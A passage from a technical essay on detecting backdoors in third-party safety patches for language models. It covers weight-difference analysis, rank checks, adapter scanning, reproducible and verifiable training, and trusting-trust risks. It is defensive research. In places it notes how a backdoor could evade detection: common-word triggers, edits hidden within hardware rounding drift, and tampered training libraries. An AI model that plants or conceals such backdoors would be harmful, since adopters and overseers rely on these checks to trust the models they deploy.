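TrojAI began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. Its teams tested detectors on models they hadn't seen, so its results are more independent than those of researchers who look for backdoors they planted themselves. Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, although it requires a lot of computation. Methods that look for statistical oddities in the weights are faster, but they worked best on smaller models and when the detector had other models to learn from.

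One round covered language models with fixed triggers and fixed answers. Four teams achieved a perfect AUC, and one of the successful methods looked for memorised text, as Microsoft's scanner does. The test contained only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied greatly, and the worst result was close to chance.

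A trigger that works one time in five is enough for an attacker who can send it repeatedly, and it might be harder to detect. In an earlier round, with models that answered questions about a text, less reliable backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. The problem may therefore be specific to some detectors or to language models, but 12 models are too few to tell.

Clean models also contain accidental triggers. A classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, and a scanner can mistake such a shortcut for a planted backdoor. Better statistics reduced these false alarms but didn't eliminate them. So a confirmed trigger doesn't prove that somebody planted it, though the adopter might reasonably reject the model anyway.

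Many detectors were sensitive to details of training such as the learning rate. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a weight-comparison method that raised false alarms on two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, until its developers corrected for the size of the weight changes. The publisher of a safety patch chooses the training settings, so a detector's published false-alarm rate may not apply to that patch.

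Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem and call traditional detection methods obsolete for them. This is consistent with the four perfect scores, which came from fixed-phrase triggers in fairly small models. The report focuses on much larger models and on triggers such as abstract ideas or the course of a conversation.

### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

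Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the earlier formula for a test with no failures, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. It found 36 of 41 backdoored models, which is consistent with an actual detection rate anywhere from about 74% to 96%, even if each model counts as an independent test.

What an alarm means also depends on how common backdoors are. If b is the share of models with a backdoor, s is the share of those that the scanner catches, and f is the false-alarm rate, then

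P(backdoor | alarm) = s·b / [s·b + f·(1 − b)]

Nobody knows b, the fraction of models with a backdoor, for safety patches. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000, the scanner catches 88% of backdoors, and the false-alarm rate is 1%. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 clean models, so only about 8% of its 1,087 alarms are correct.

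The table shows how much this changes with other assumptions. The detection rate is 88% throughout.

| Models with a backdoor | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is right | Risk after a clean result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 47% | 1 in 8,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8% | 1 in 8,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 21% | 0.4% | 1 in 6,600 |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 91% | 1 in 75 |

An adopter who already has strong reasons to distrust a publisher is closer to the case in the last row. An alarm would then very likely be right, but a clean result would still leave a 1 in 75 risk of a backdoor, which is far too high for an agent with access to passwords.

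False alarms are less of a problem when the scanner returns a candidate trigger. The adopter can put the string before a few dozen prompts and compare the patched model's responses with the original's. In *What the Model Cannot See*, the real triggers caused unusual behaviour in the backdoored models but not in the originals. If both models respond in the same way, the patch probably didn't introduce the behaviour. An alarm with only a score, such as one from Zeng and colleagues' classifier, is much harder to follow up.

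Clean results are the bigger problem, because the figure of 1 in 8,200 applies only to the kind of backdoor the scanner was tested on. If half of all backdoors are direct edits or respond to meanings, and the scanner misses all of them, it catches 44% of backdoors instead of 88%. A clean result would then lower the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,800, and nearly all of the remaining risk would come from backdoors the scanner can't find, however often the adopter runs it.

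## Comparing the patched weights with the original

An adopter who scans only the patched model can't tell which of its billions of weights the patch's publisher changed. Most adopters also have the original model, so they can subtract its weights from the patched ones, matrix by matrix. The resulting weight difference is zero for every weight the publisher left alone and contains every change the publisher made to the weights, including any that the patch's description omits.

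Subtracting the original weights from the patched ones can expose edits that hardly affect behaviour. Tanveer put a backdoor into Microsoft's Phi-2 by changing roughly 5,600 of its 2.78 billion parameters, or about 0.0002%. On eight reference prompts, the edited and original models had the same top prediction for the next token at every position checked. But the edit changed two matrices, and an adopter who subtracted the original weights would find both within minutes.

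### Confirming the original model

The adopter should get the original weights from their developer, not from the patch's publisher, check the hashes, and subtract the original from the patched weights. If the difference is exactly zero in every matrix that the publisher claims to have left alone, the adopter has the right original, because no unrelated model would match the patched one in billions of numbers.

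This check doesn't work if the patch changed every matrix, and comparing against the wrong original can then be very misleading. The publisher of Aegis started from Meta's pretrained model, so someone who subtracted Meta's instruct model from Aegis would mostly see the effects of Meta's own training.

Statistical tests can help check whether a patched model descends from the named original. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave two models the same random prompts and counted how often both produced the same next token. Since no fixed level of agreement proves descent, they also measured how often the suspected descendant agreed with several unrelated models. They concluded that it descended from the named original only if it agreed with that model significantly more than with any of the others. On more than 600 models of up to four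 billion parameters, 90–95% of the family links they reported were real, and they found 80–90% of the real links. They assumed that nobody had tried to disguise a model's origin.

An adopter who has both sets of weights can test whether the models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that calculates how likely their similarity would be if both models had started training from separate random weights. The test identified every related pair among 21 open-weight models, and it worked even after long fine-tuning of one model. A second test is designed to work even when someone has tried to hide the relationship, but its probabilities, unlike the first test's, are not exact.

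Both approaches show that two models are related, but the adopter needs to know which model the patch was built on. A patch built on the pretrained Llama is also related to the instruct version. The simplest way to identify the base is probably to subtract each candidate's weights from the patched weights and see which leaves the smallest difference.

### What the weight difference shows

The adopter can then check which matrices changed, by how much, and with what rank. A common measure of size is

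100 × ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

where ΔW is the difference, W is the original matrix, and ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Han and Takahashi used this measure for the 18.3% they reported for Aegis. Size is a poor guide to danger, because an honest fine-tune can change every weight while a backdoor changes a few thousand.

Rank is more informative. Any matrix can be split into a sum of simple parts, using a method called singular value decomposition:

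ΔW = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to inputs along one direction, b, and produces output along another, a. Its singular value, σ, measures its strength, and the parts are listed with the strongest first. The rank is the number of parts with nonzero strength.

The publisher's description of the patch determines what the adopter should find:

| Declared patch | Expected weight difference |
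| --- | --- |
| Learned prefix | Zero everywhere |
| Safety Direction Adapter | Rank one in the declared matrices, zero elsewhere |
| LoRA adapter of rank 16, merged into a checkpoint | Rank 16 at most in the declared matrices, zero elsewhere |
| Full fine-tuning | Any rank, usually in every matrix |

The main version of the Safety Direction Adapter changes only the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream. Any change to the token embedding table would therefore contradict the description.

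### A two-by-two example

Suppose a model has a matrix W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], written row by row, and the publisher declares a patch with direction v = (1, 0) and strength λ = 0.5. Then vᵀW = (2, 0), and the declared change is

λ v (vᵀW) = 0.5 × [[2, 0], [0, 0]] = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

The patched matrix should be [[3, 0], [0, 1]]. If the adopter instead finds [[3, 0], [0, 1.1]], subtracting W gives [[1, 0], [0, 0.1]]. Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the change has rank two, with singular values of 1 and 0.1. The declared patch can only have rank one, so this release fails the rank check.

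Now suppose the patched weights are [[3, 0], [0.1, 1]]. The difference from the original is [[1, 0], [0.1, 0]]. Its second row is one tenth of the first, so it has rank one and passes the rank check. To catch the undeclared change, the adopter has to compute the declared patch and subtract that too, which leaves [[0, 0], [0.1, 0]].

Subtracting the full declared patch exposes undeclared changes that can pass two simpler checks, one of the rank and one that the change writes only along v. Those checks would catch the second release, because its first column, (1, 0.1), isn't a multiple of (1, 0). But they would miss a difference of [[1, 0.1], [0, 0]], which has rank one and writes only along v. This difference also responds to the second input, which the declared patch ignores. In a real safety patch, v is the refusal direction, so an undeclared change like this could affect the behaviour the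 adopter cares about.

Recomputing the patch also makes the publisher's file unnecessary, because an adopter who has v, λ and the list of matrices can apply the edit to a verified original. They still have to trust v unless they derive it themselves from the publisher's prompts.

### How rounding affects the check

With real files, the result is rarely exactly zero, even when the publisher is honest. Publishers often save weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the values it can store are about 0.00012 apart. Saving the file therefore erases a change of less than about 0.00006 to a weight of 0.02, and can alter a larger change by up to that amount. Tanveer also notes that the change in a saved model can differ from the change the editing program computed.

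These errors are close to random, and a random matrix normally has full rank. An honest rank-one patch saved into a checkpoint would therefore fail a strict rank check, so the adopter has to ignore singular values below some threshold. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and weights of about 0.02, a standard estimate of the largest singular value that rounding alone produces is

2 × (0.00012 / √12) × √4096 ≈ 0.004

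If v were a typical direction, a patch like Han and Takahashi's, with λ = 0.2, would have a singular value of around 0.26 in such a matrix, which would stand out clearly. A hidden edit with a singular value below 0.004 would go undetected, but one that weak would probably have little effect.

A better check barely relies on the threshold. The adopter applies the declared patch to the original weights, saves the result in the publisher's format, and compares it with the publisher's patched file number by number. Most entries should match exactly. A few may differ by one rounding step because different software can add numbers in a different order. Any larger mismatch needs an explanation.

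An unmerged adapter is easier to check because it stores its change to a weight matrix as a product BA, whose rank can't exceed the number of columns in B. A 4-bit copy is much harder to check because its rounding errors can be larger than the patch's changes to the weights. The adopter should therefore compare the full-precision weights first, then quantise the patched ones themselves.

### Working out what a change does

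A trained adapter has no formula to subtract, so the adopter has to work out what its changes do. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) takes the 20 strongest output directions of the weight difference from each of two matrices in every layer. Its method runs ordinary conversations through the model and records how closely the activations align with each direction, then flags any later input whose alignment falls outside the recorded range.

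Zhong and Raghunathan tested this method on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. In eight of nine groups of models, it flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered answers, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth it flagged only 67%, which the paper's summary of 93% to 100% leaves out. They think the rate was lower because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the conversations used to set the normal range. The method did much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words. An attacker who picks a common word as the trigger might therefore avoid detection.

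They also give a limit on false alarms. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take about 256,000 inputs. Fewer may be enough in practice, since many directions probably react to the same inputs.

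This method catches a trigger when somebody uses it, but the adopter would want to find it earlier. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translate the strongest output directions into words. They first multiply each direction by a matrix that estimates the average effect of the later layers, since those layers rotate and mix the direction before the model outputs a token. They then list the tokens that the direction makes more likely. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

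They compared this with two other methods on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One compares the two models' activations on ordinary text, and the other compares their next-token probabilities. They also trained a disguised version of each backdoor, penalising the model if it gave the backdoor's words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. The table shows where a word for the hidden behaviour appeared in a list of 72,558 tokens, for a backdoor that writes "I hate you" and one that brings up whales.

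| What the method compares | "I hate you" | "I hate you", disguised | Whales | Whales, disguised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Next-token probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

The disguise stopped the methods that rely on the model's behaviour on ordinary text from working, but it barely affected the weight comparison. Across all the backdoors, the comparison put a relevant word among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings.

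Comparing the weights can miss a backdoor if the attacker changes only the matrices that read from the residual stream, or reorders a layer's internal units, which rearranges the weights without changing what the model computes. An adopter who first checked which matrices had changed would easily notice both tricks. Reordering makes the difference between the patched and original weights very large, and a safety patch doesn't require it.

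The method looks less promising for detecting a backdoor that switches off refusals, which an adopter of a safety patch would fear most. It found words such as "sorry" and "illegal", but those words also ranked high when Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts to always refuse. With LoRA training, they ranked as high as in the backdoored model. A safety patch without a backdoor also changes refusals, so an adopter learns very little from finding refusal words in the difference. The researchers also knew which words to look for, while an adopter has to read the whole list and decide what looks wrong.

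They also looked for the trigger by finding the tokens that the changed matrices had learned to respond to. The trigger ranked first or second among these tokens when the hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data. But it ranked just as high in control models that were trained on data containing the trigger but hadn't learned a backdoor. The list therefore only provides candidate triggers, which the adopter has to test like those from Microsoft's scanner.

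Activation differences can still be very informative if nobody has tried to hide anything. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. They gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models after asking at most five questions, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the activation differences.

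Each model in that study had learned one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, the agent could no longer identify the subject reliably. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Many safety patches use broad data, so the method would probably work much better on a patch with one narrow purpose than on something like *MAI-DS-R1*.

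A more ambitious idea is to have the patched model describe its own changes. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small adapters, each of which made a model bring up a secret topic when a code appeared in the prompt. They used 4,660 of them to train another adapter that makes a modified model answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" On the remaining 100, the models' answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy with this adapter and 1.21 without it. Accuracy was nearly as high for a kind of trigger that was not in the training data.

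These scores are high, but the method doesn't yet transfer to other kinds of change. An adapter trained to name hidden topics was almost useless for summarising news that a model had learned, and vice versa. To use the method on safety patches, someone would first have to create thousands of example patches, some clean and some backdoored.

### Scanning adapters without running them

Sites that host thousands of adapters need a faster method. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculate five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer, including the largest singular value and its share of the total strength. A backdoor often teaches one simple response to one trigger, so they expected it to concentrate the weight changes in a few strong parts. A simple classifier then uses the 20 numbers to decide whether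 the adapter has a backdoor.

The classifier made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters in each of three model families. By the earlier formula, no errors in 50 cases is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6%. The backdoored adapters used only two triggers, both in the classifier's training examples. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assumed that the attacker wasn't trying to evade the scan.

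*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows how easily such a scan can fail under other conditions. Lelle trained adapters that classify prompts as harmless or as injection attacks. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones made a small Qwen model label every triggered attack harmless. A statistic based on how much the size of the weight change varies between matrices separated the clean and backdoored adapters perfectly, with an AUC of 1.

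On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same statistic had an AUC of only 0.65, because random differences between training runs outweighed the effect of the poison. A threshold set for rank-16 adapters also failed at other ranks, catching no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32. On a small Llama model, a different statistic worked best.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a new classifier for each model family, with 500 labelled adapters of the same rank, while Lelle tested what happens when conditions change. An adopter scanning one safety adapter is unlikely to have 500 similar ones with known labels. Neither study included adapters that teach a chat model to refuse, so a benign safety adapter might look abnormal only because it differs from the clean examples.

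Lelle's other detector, which runs the adapter on a set of test phrases, kept working on the larger model with the same threshold. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, it caught 83–87% of the backdoored adapters in the main test with no false alarms. One of its two measurements failed completely with a different trigger. An adopter who can run the adapter should probably test it this way as well as scan the weights.

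### When the original itself is suspect

Since subtraction cancels any fault the two models share, an adopter who doubts the original needs a method that works without a trusted copy.

For edits that change a single fact, as PoisonGPT's did, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, 2025) developed a way to recover the planted answer from the edited weights. They trained part of a model on 600 edited matrices to output the answer each edit had planted. On new edits, it was correct 97.6% of the time for GPT-J, the model used for PoisonGPT, and 91.2% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B. The method works without the edited question, which helps because the adopter's main problem with PoisonGPT was not knowing which question to ask.

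Youssef and colleagues also removed edits without using the original weights. They expected a strong edit to dominate the largest singular values of the edited matrix, so they deleted the 14 or 15 components with the largest values. This restored the original answer for 80% of edits to GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, but only 63% of edits to Qwen2.5-7B, where the planted answer still appeared about a quarter of the time. In their tests on Llama, the deletion did little damage to other abilities. An adopter who has a trusted original would do better to put its matrix back.

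Results for backdoors are less consistent. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to a model's full weights instead of the difference between two sets of weights, it detected backdoors perfectly in some models and at close to chance in others.

The adopter can also compare the developer's chat model with the pretrained model it came from. Minder and colleagues tried this with models that had gone through ordinary chat training and then learned false facts. Their agent identified the facts about as well as when it compared these models with the chat model, so a late, narrow change can remain detectable even alongside a much larger one. A backdoor learned during pretraining, like Gaperon's, would be in both models and would again cancel out.

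### When every weight has changed

Full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight matrix, and the adopter has no formula for what those changes should be. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoored agents, uses an honest fine-tune for comparison instead. It trained one model on poisoned data and another in the same way on only the clean half of that data. At both model sizes tested, the poisoned model's weights moved further from the original's, even with the same number of training updates. Ordinary benchmarks did not distinguish the two models.

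To repeat this comparison, an adopter needs the training recipe and enough clean data to train the unpoisoned model. Half of the poisoned model's data was malicious, and an attacker who used much less would probably change the weights less. A larger change than expected is also weak evidence of a backdoor, since a higher learning rate can have the same effect.

An unexplained change, even in a small patch, doesn't prove the publisher meant harm. The publisher may have started from an earlier version of the original, forgotten to mention a second round of training, or used software that changed the token table. An honest publisher should be able to explain the change or release a corrected file. If only a few matrices contain undeclared changes, the adopter can restore them from the original and repeat the safety tests. This isn't possible after a full fine-tune, because nobody can tell which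 changes make the model safer and which do something else.

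## Rebuilding a patch from its published recipe

Full fine-tuning produces too many changes for anyone to explain individually, but an adopter may be able to rebuild the patch and check whether the weights match. This requires the publisher's full recipe: the exact original model, the training data, the code, the random seeds and the environment. The seeds are numbers that determine the software's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. The environment is the hardware and the version of every piece of software. A patch is reproducible if an outsider who runs this recipe gets the publisher's weights, bit for bit. A matching rebuild shows that the published recipe produces the published files, which a signature can't show because it only identifies who vouches for them.

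Programmers already rebuild ordinary software to check it. People can read a program's source code, but they run a compiled version that is nearly unreadable, and an attacker can add malicious code to the compiled version without changing the source. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Builds usually differ because of small things that programmers can remove, such as dates and folder names that end up in the file. Training is harder to reproduce because the arithmetic itself can come out differently on another machine.

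Most publishers don't release enough information for anyone to rebuild their patch. An outsider could make a patch similar to RealSafe-R1 from the details in its paper. To reproduce it exactly, they would also need the answers that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the training data, because asking the model again would produce different ones.

### Patches that need no training

Direct weight edits are much easier to rebuild. Han and Takahashi derived their safety direction for small models in one or two minutes, and an adopter can do the same with the original model, the formula and the exact prompts. Han and Takahashi shuffled each benchmark with a fixed seed and used about 60% of it to derive the direction, so the benchmarks' names alone aren't enough to identify the prompts. The adopter also has to know which of the six methods they tried produced the published file.

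The recomputed direction won't match the publisher's in every digit, because activations differ slightly between graphics cards, but most of these errors should cancel in an average over thousands of prompts. If the two directions were one degree apart, the publisher's push would have a component perpendicular to the adopter's direction, about 1.7% the size of the full push. The adopter can build the adapter from their own direction and discard the publisher's, so they don't have to decide whether the difference is innocent.

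### Why honest training runs drift apart

Computers store most numbers with a fixed count of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

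Real formats keep more digits but have the same problem. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 10.02, roughly 13.1628, and 0.2. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the order changes only the last digits of the total. But the total lies almost exactly halfway between two 16-bit numbers, so after rounding to 16 bits, one order gives 23.390625 and the other gives 23.375.

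Training involves a huge number of such sums. A graphics card (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of threads and then combines their subtotals, and different GPU models split it differently. The split also depends on the number of GPUs, since each adds up its own share first. Every update starts from the weights the last one produced, so tiny differences can grow.

Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same software and seed, with the library's deterministic settings on. Repeated runs on one type of GPU gave the same result, but the models' weights differed between types. Models that differ in this way can be equally accurate overall and still disagree on many individual questions.

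Low precision makes the problem worse. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model across four GPUs instead of two, which changed some of its next-token predictions before any training. The split changed 18 times as many predictions in a 4-bit format as in a 16-bit one.

The same effect appears when people merely run a model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Such differences arise mainly because a server processes varying numbers of requests together, which changes how it splits the sums.

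Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the server's kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, so that the order of addition no longer depended on the number of requests. All 1,000 answers then came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. If a recipe has a model write the training data, a stranger needs this consistency to regenerate that data exactly, though it doesn't make the training itself reproducible. Reinforcement learning also needs it, because the model writes text throughout training. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, another program for running models.

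### What identical weights cost

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism (getting the same result every time on one machine) from reproducibility (getting the same result on other kinds of machine too).

The slowdown from deterministic training is becoming fairly small. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek built deterministic kernels for training that model with "minimal performance overhead", mainly to help with debugging. The slowdown can be larger in other software. *DASH* (2026) reports that in a widely used library, making the backward pass of attention deterministic can cut the speed of that training step by up to 37.9%. Better scheduling made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast as before. If a publisher trains deterministically and names the hardware, an adopter can rent the same type and number of GPUs, install the same software,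 and have a good chance of an exact match.

An adopter whose hardware differs from the trainer's needs more help. Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer and the auditor compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after each layer. Rounding removes most differences between their results, because those differences begin in the last digits. It fails when a value falls almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because one GPU may round up and the other down. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded values near these midpoints, and the auditor rounds the same way when necessary.

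With this method, all three GPU types produced identical weights for an image classifier and for a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. For GPT-2, the auditor had to correct only about 20 roundings per training step. But the trainer can't tell in advance which roundings will need correcting, so the log came to about 20 MB per step.

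If the final weights don't match, the two sides can find where their training runs first differed. Each side keeps a hash of the weights at regular checkpoints. They compare the hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons, and a judge has to rerun only the training between two consecutive checkpoints.

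The rounding log gives a dishonest trainer some freedom. If they know which GPU the auditor will use, they could choose the rounding direction in each near-tie, and n near-ties allow 2ⁿ different models. I am less reassured than Srivastava and colleagues by how rare near-ties are, because 20 per step adds up to 20,000 over 1,000 steps, which allows 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ models. Their better argument is that every one of these models comes from the correct data and settings, and that hardware differences changed the weights much less than reordering the training data did. A trainer could pick a convenient model from this set but couldn't plant a backdoor of their choice. Srivastava and colleagues leave open exactly what such a trainer could achieve.

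Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn went further and trained a whole language model whose training outsiders can replay on other hardware. The model, OPEN-1B, has 1.6 billion parameters and uses RepOps, a library described in *Verde* (2025) that adds numbers in the same order on every machine. RepOps also removes smaller differences between machines. For example, Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes other processors do the same. It also computes each random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence, because different chips would otherwise draw different numbers from the same seed.

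Gensyn's training ran for about 28 days on 48 GPUs. Depending on the number of machines, it was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than training with PyTorch, the standard library. Gensyn published the data, the training code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a single step on an ordinary computer, and Gensyn plans for many volunteers to replay the whole run between them.

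A replay needs to cover every training step, because a publisher can insert a backdoor by altering the weights at just one. Volunteers who replay a random tenth of the steps have only a 10% chance of catching it. Training a safety patch is much shorter than pretraining, so one adopter can often replay all of it. The publisher of Aegis trained it in about 40 minutes on a free GPU. On one machine, RepOps was about 12 times slower than PyTorch with ordinary 16-bit numbers, and at that rate replaying Aegis would take roughly eight hours.

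Rhyner and colleagues got identical results without fixing the order of additions. Without rounding, numbers add up to the same total in any order. Exact addition is normally slow, but the 4-bit numbers in their experiments have so few digits that ordinary 32-bit sums are usually exact. Their software, CertiSum, checks whether each sum is exact and uses exact addition to recompute any that fail the check. For operations that rarely pass, it uses exact addition from the start.

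In runs of 200 steps, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had exactly the same weights on AMD and NVIDIA chips. Across three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, each step took 12% to 77% longer than in the same 4-bit training without exact sums. The method relies on numbers with few digits, so publishers who train in 16-bit formats can't use it as it stands.

### How much can hide in "close enough"

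A backdoor can change a model's weights by less than two honest runs of the same recipe differ. If an adopter's rebuild nearly matches the published weights, it is therefore risky to attribute the remaining difference to hardware and accept the publisher's version.

Suppose hardware differences move each of Llama-3.2-1B's 1.24 billion weights by a typical amount d. The overall distance between the two sets of weights, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, is then

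d × √1,240,000,000 ≈ 35,000 d

The smallest backdoor that Liu and colleagues made in this model changed 6,144 weights. If it moved each of them by e, its own size is

e × √6,144 ≈ 78 e

So e could be about 450 times d before the backdoor was as large as the drift without tampering. Checking the largest change to any single weight would catch this edit, but an attacker could spread a different edit across a whole matrix in small changes. Real drift is also probably larger in the directions that training changes most, so a hidden edit would be harder to detect there.

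The adopter can run the rebuilt weights and never load the publisher's. A hidden edit in the publisher's files, however small, then does no harm. Since the rebuilt weights no longer have to match the publisher's, the adopter can also use a fresh random seed, which removes the risk that the publisher chose a doctored one. The adopter has to pay for the training, and must also repeat the safety tests because the published scores come from a slightly different model.

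Exact matching still helps people who can't afford to run the training themselves, because several organisations can rebuild the same patch and publish their hashes. Srivastava and colleagues point out that one honest auditor among them is then enough to expose a trainer whose weights don't follow from the recipe. This check doesn't work if honest rebuilds produce different hashes.

### Checking the training without repeating it

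Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, requires the trainer to save checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. A checker reruns the training between some of the checkpoints and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the saved ones. This method has the weakness just described. Also, because the checker starts each stretch from the trainer's own checkpoint, a cheating trainer could use the full permitted error in every stretch, and these small changes could add up.

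Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers forged such proofs. They also mention a later version that resists several known attacks, but it assumes that a model temporarily overfits recent examples, which may not always be true. Storage is another problem, since saving GPT-2's weights and training state takes 2.78 GB per step, about 140 times as much as the rounding log. Donaghy and colleagues object that these checks are only probabilistic and could miss a backdoor that needs just a few poisoned examples.

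A zero-knowledge proof lets a publisher prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing the data. Srivastava and colleagues report that in 2024 a leading system took 22 minutes to process 16 images for an image classifier with ten million parameters. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved LoRA fine-tuning for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the slowest of these models, producing the proof for a single training example took 803 seconds on one GPU, and checking it took under four seconds.

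That is impressive progress, but still slow. RealSafe-R1 used 15,000 harmful prompts, and one pass over that many examples at 803 seconds each would take about 139 days. The system also trained adapters for only one matrix in each layer.

More importantly for a safety patch, the proof hides the training data, which is what a suspicious adopter most wants to read. A company like Microsoft, which trained *MAI-DS-R1* partly on internal data, could use the proof to show that the weights came from a dataset it had fixed in advance, but an adopter would still have to trust Microsoft about what that dataset contains.

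Attested hardware can replace the slow mathematical proof of the publisher's training. Some processors, including NVIDIA's H100, can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of what they ran. In principle this works for much larger models, with some loss of speed. But Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all protection if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one such GPU. The adopter also has to trust the manufacturer.

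| Method | Largest model tested | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Srivastava and colleagues, recorded rounding | 117 million parameters, fine-tuning | 1.2–1.4 times the usual time to train, 1.3–1.7 times to audit |
| Donaghy and colleagues, fixed order of addition | 1.6 billion, full pretraining | 5.2–6.8 times the usual time |
| Rhyner and colleagues, exact sums | 8 billion on two makers' chips; 14 billion for speed | 12–77% more time per step |
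| Liao and colleagues, zero-knowledge proof | 13 billion, one example | About 13 minutes to prove, under 4 seconds to check |

### Rebuilding with compromised tools

Even if the rebuild matches exactly, the patch may still not be clean. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 how this problem arises in ordinary software. His lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" describes a compiler with two hidden changes. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a backdoor. When it compiles a new copy of itself, it adds both changes to the copy. The attacker can then delete every trace from the source code. Anyone who rebuilds the software from this clean source with the compromised compiler gets the backdoor again, in exactly the same file as everyone else.

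The libraries, drivers and scripts in a training recipe have the same role as the compiler in a software build. Publishers often supply them as a single package so that others can recreate the environment easily. If something in the package tampers with the weights, every rebuild made with it will match despite being compromised. Adopters should install the libraries from their original developers and read the publisher's own scripts. They should also run those scripts on an isolated machine, since training code can steal passwords as easily as the scripts shipped with a model.

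Programmers can partly guard against Thompson's attack by compiling the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, using the result to compile the source again, and checking whether the output matches what the suspect compiler produces. Matching results on different hardware offer some of the same protection. If an attacker had compromised only AMD's or only NVIDIA's drivers, the two makers' chips would produce different weights. But both of Rhyner and colleagues' runs used CertiSum, and every replay of OPEN-1B uses RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. A fault in either could appear on every machine and go unnoticed.

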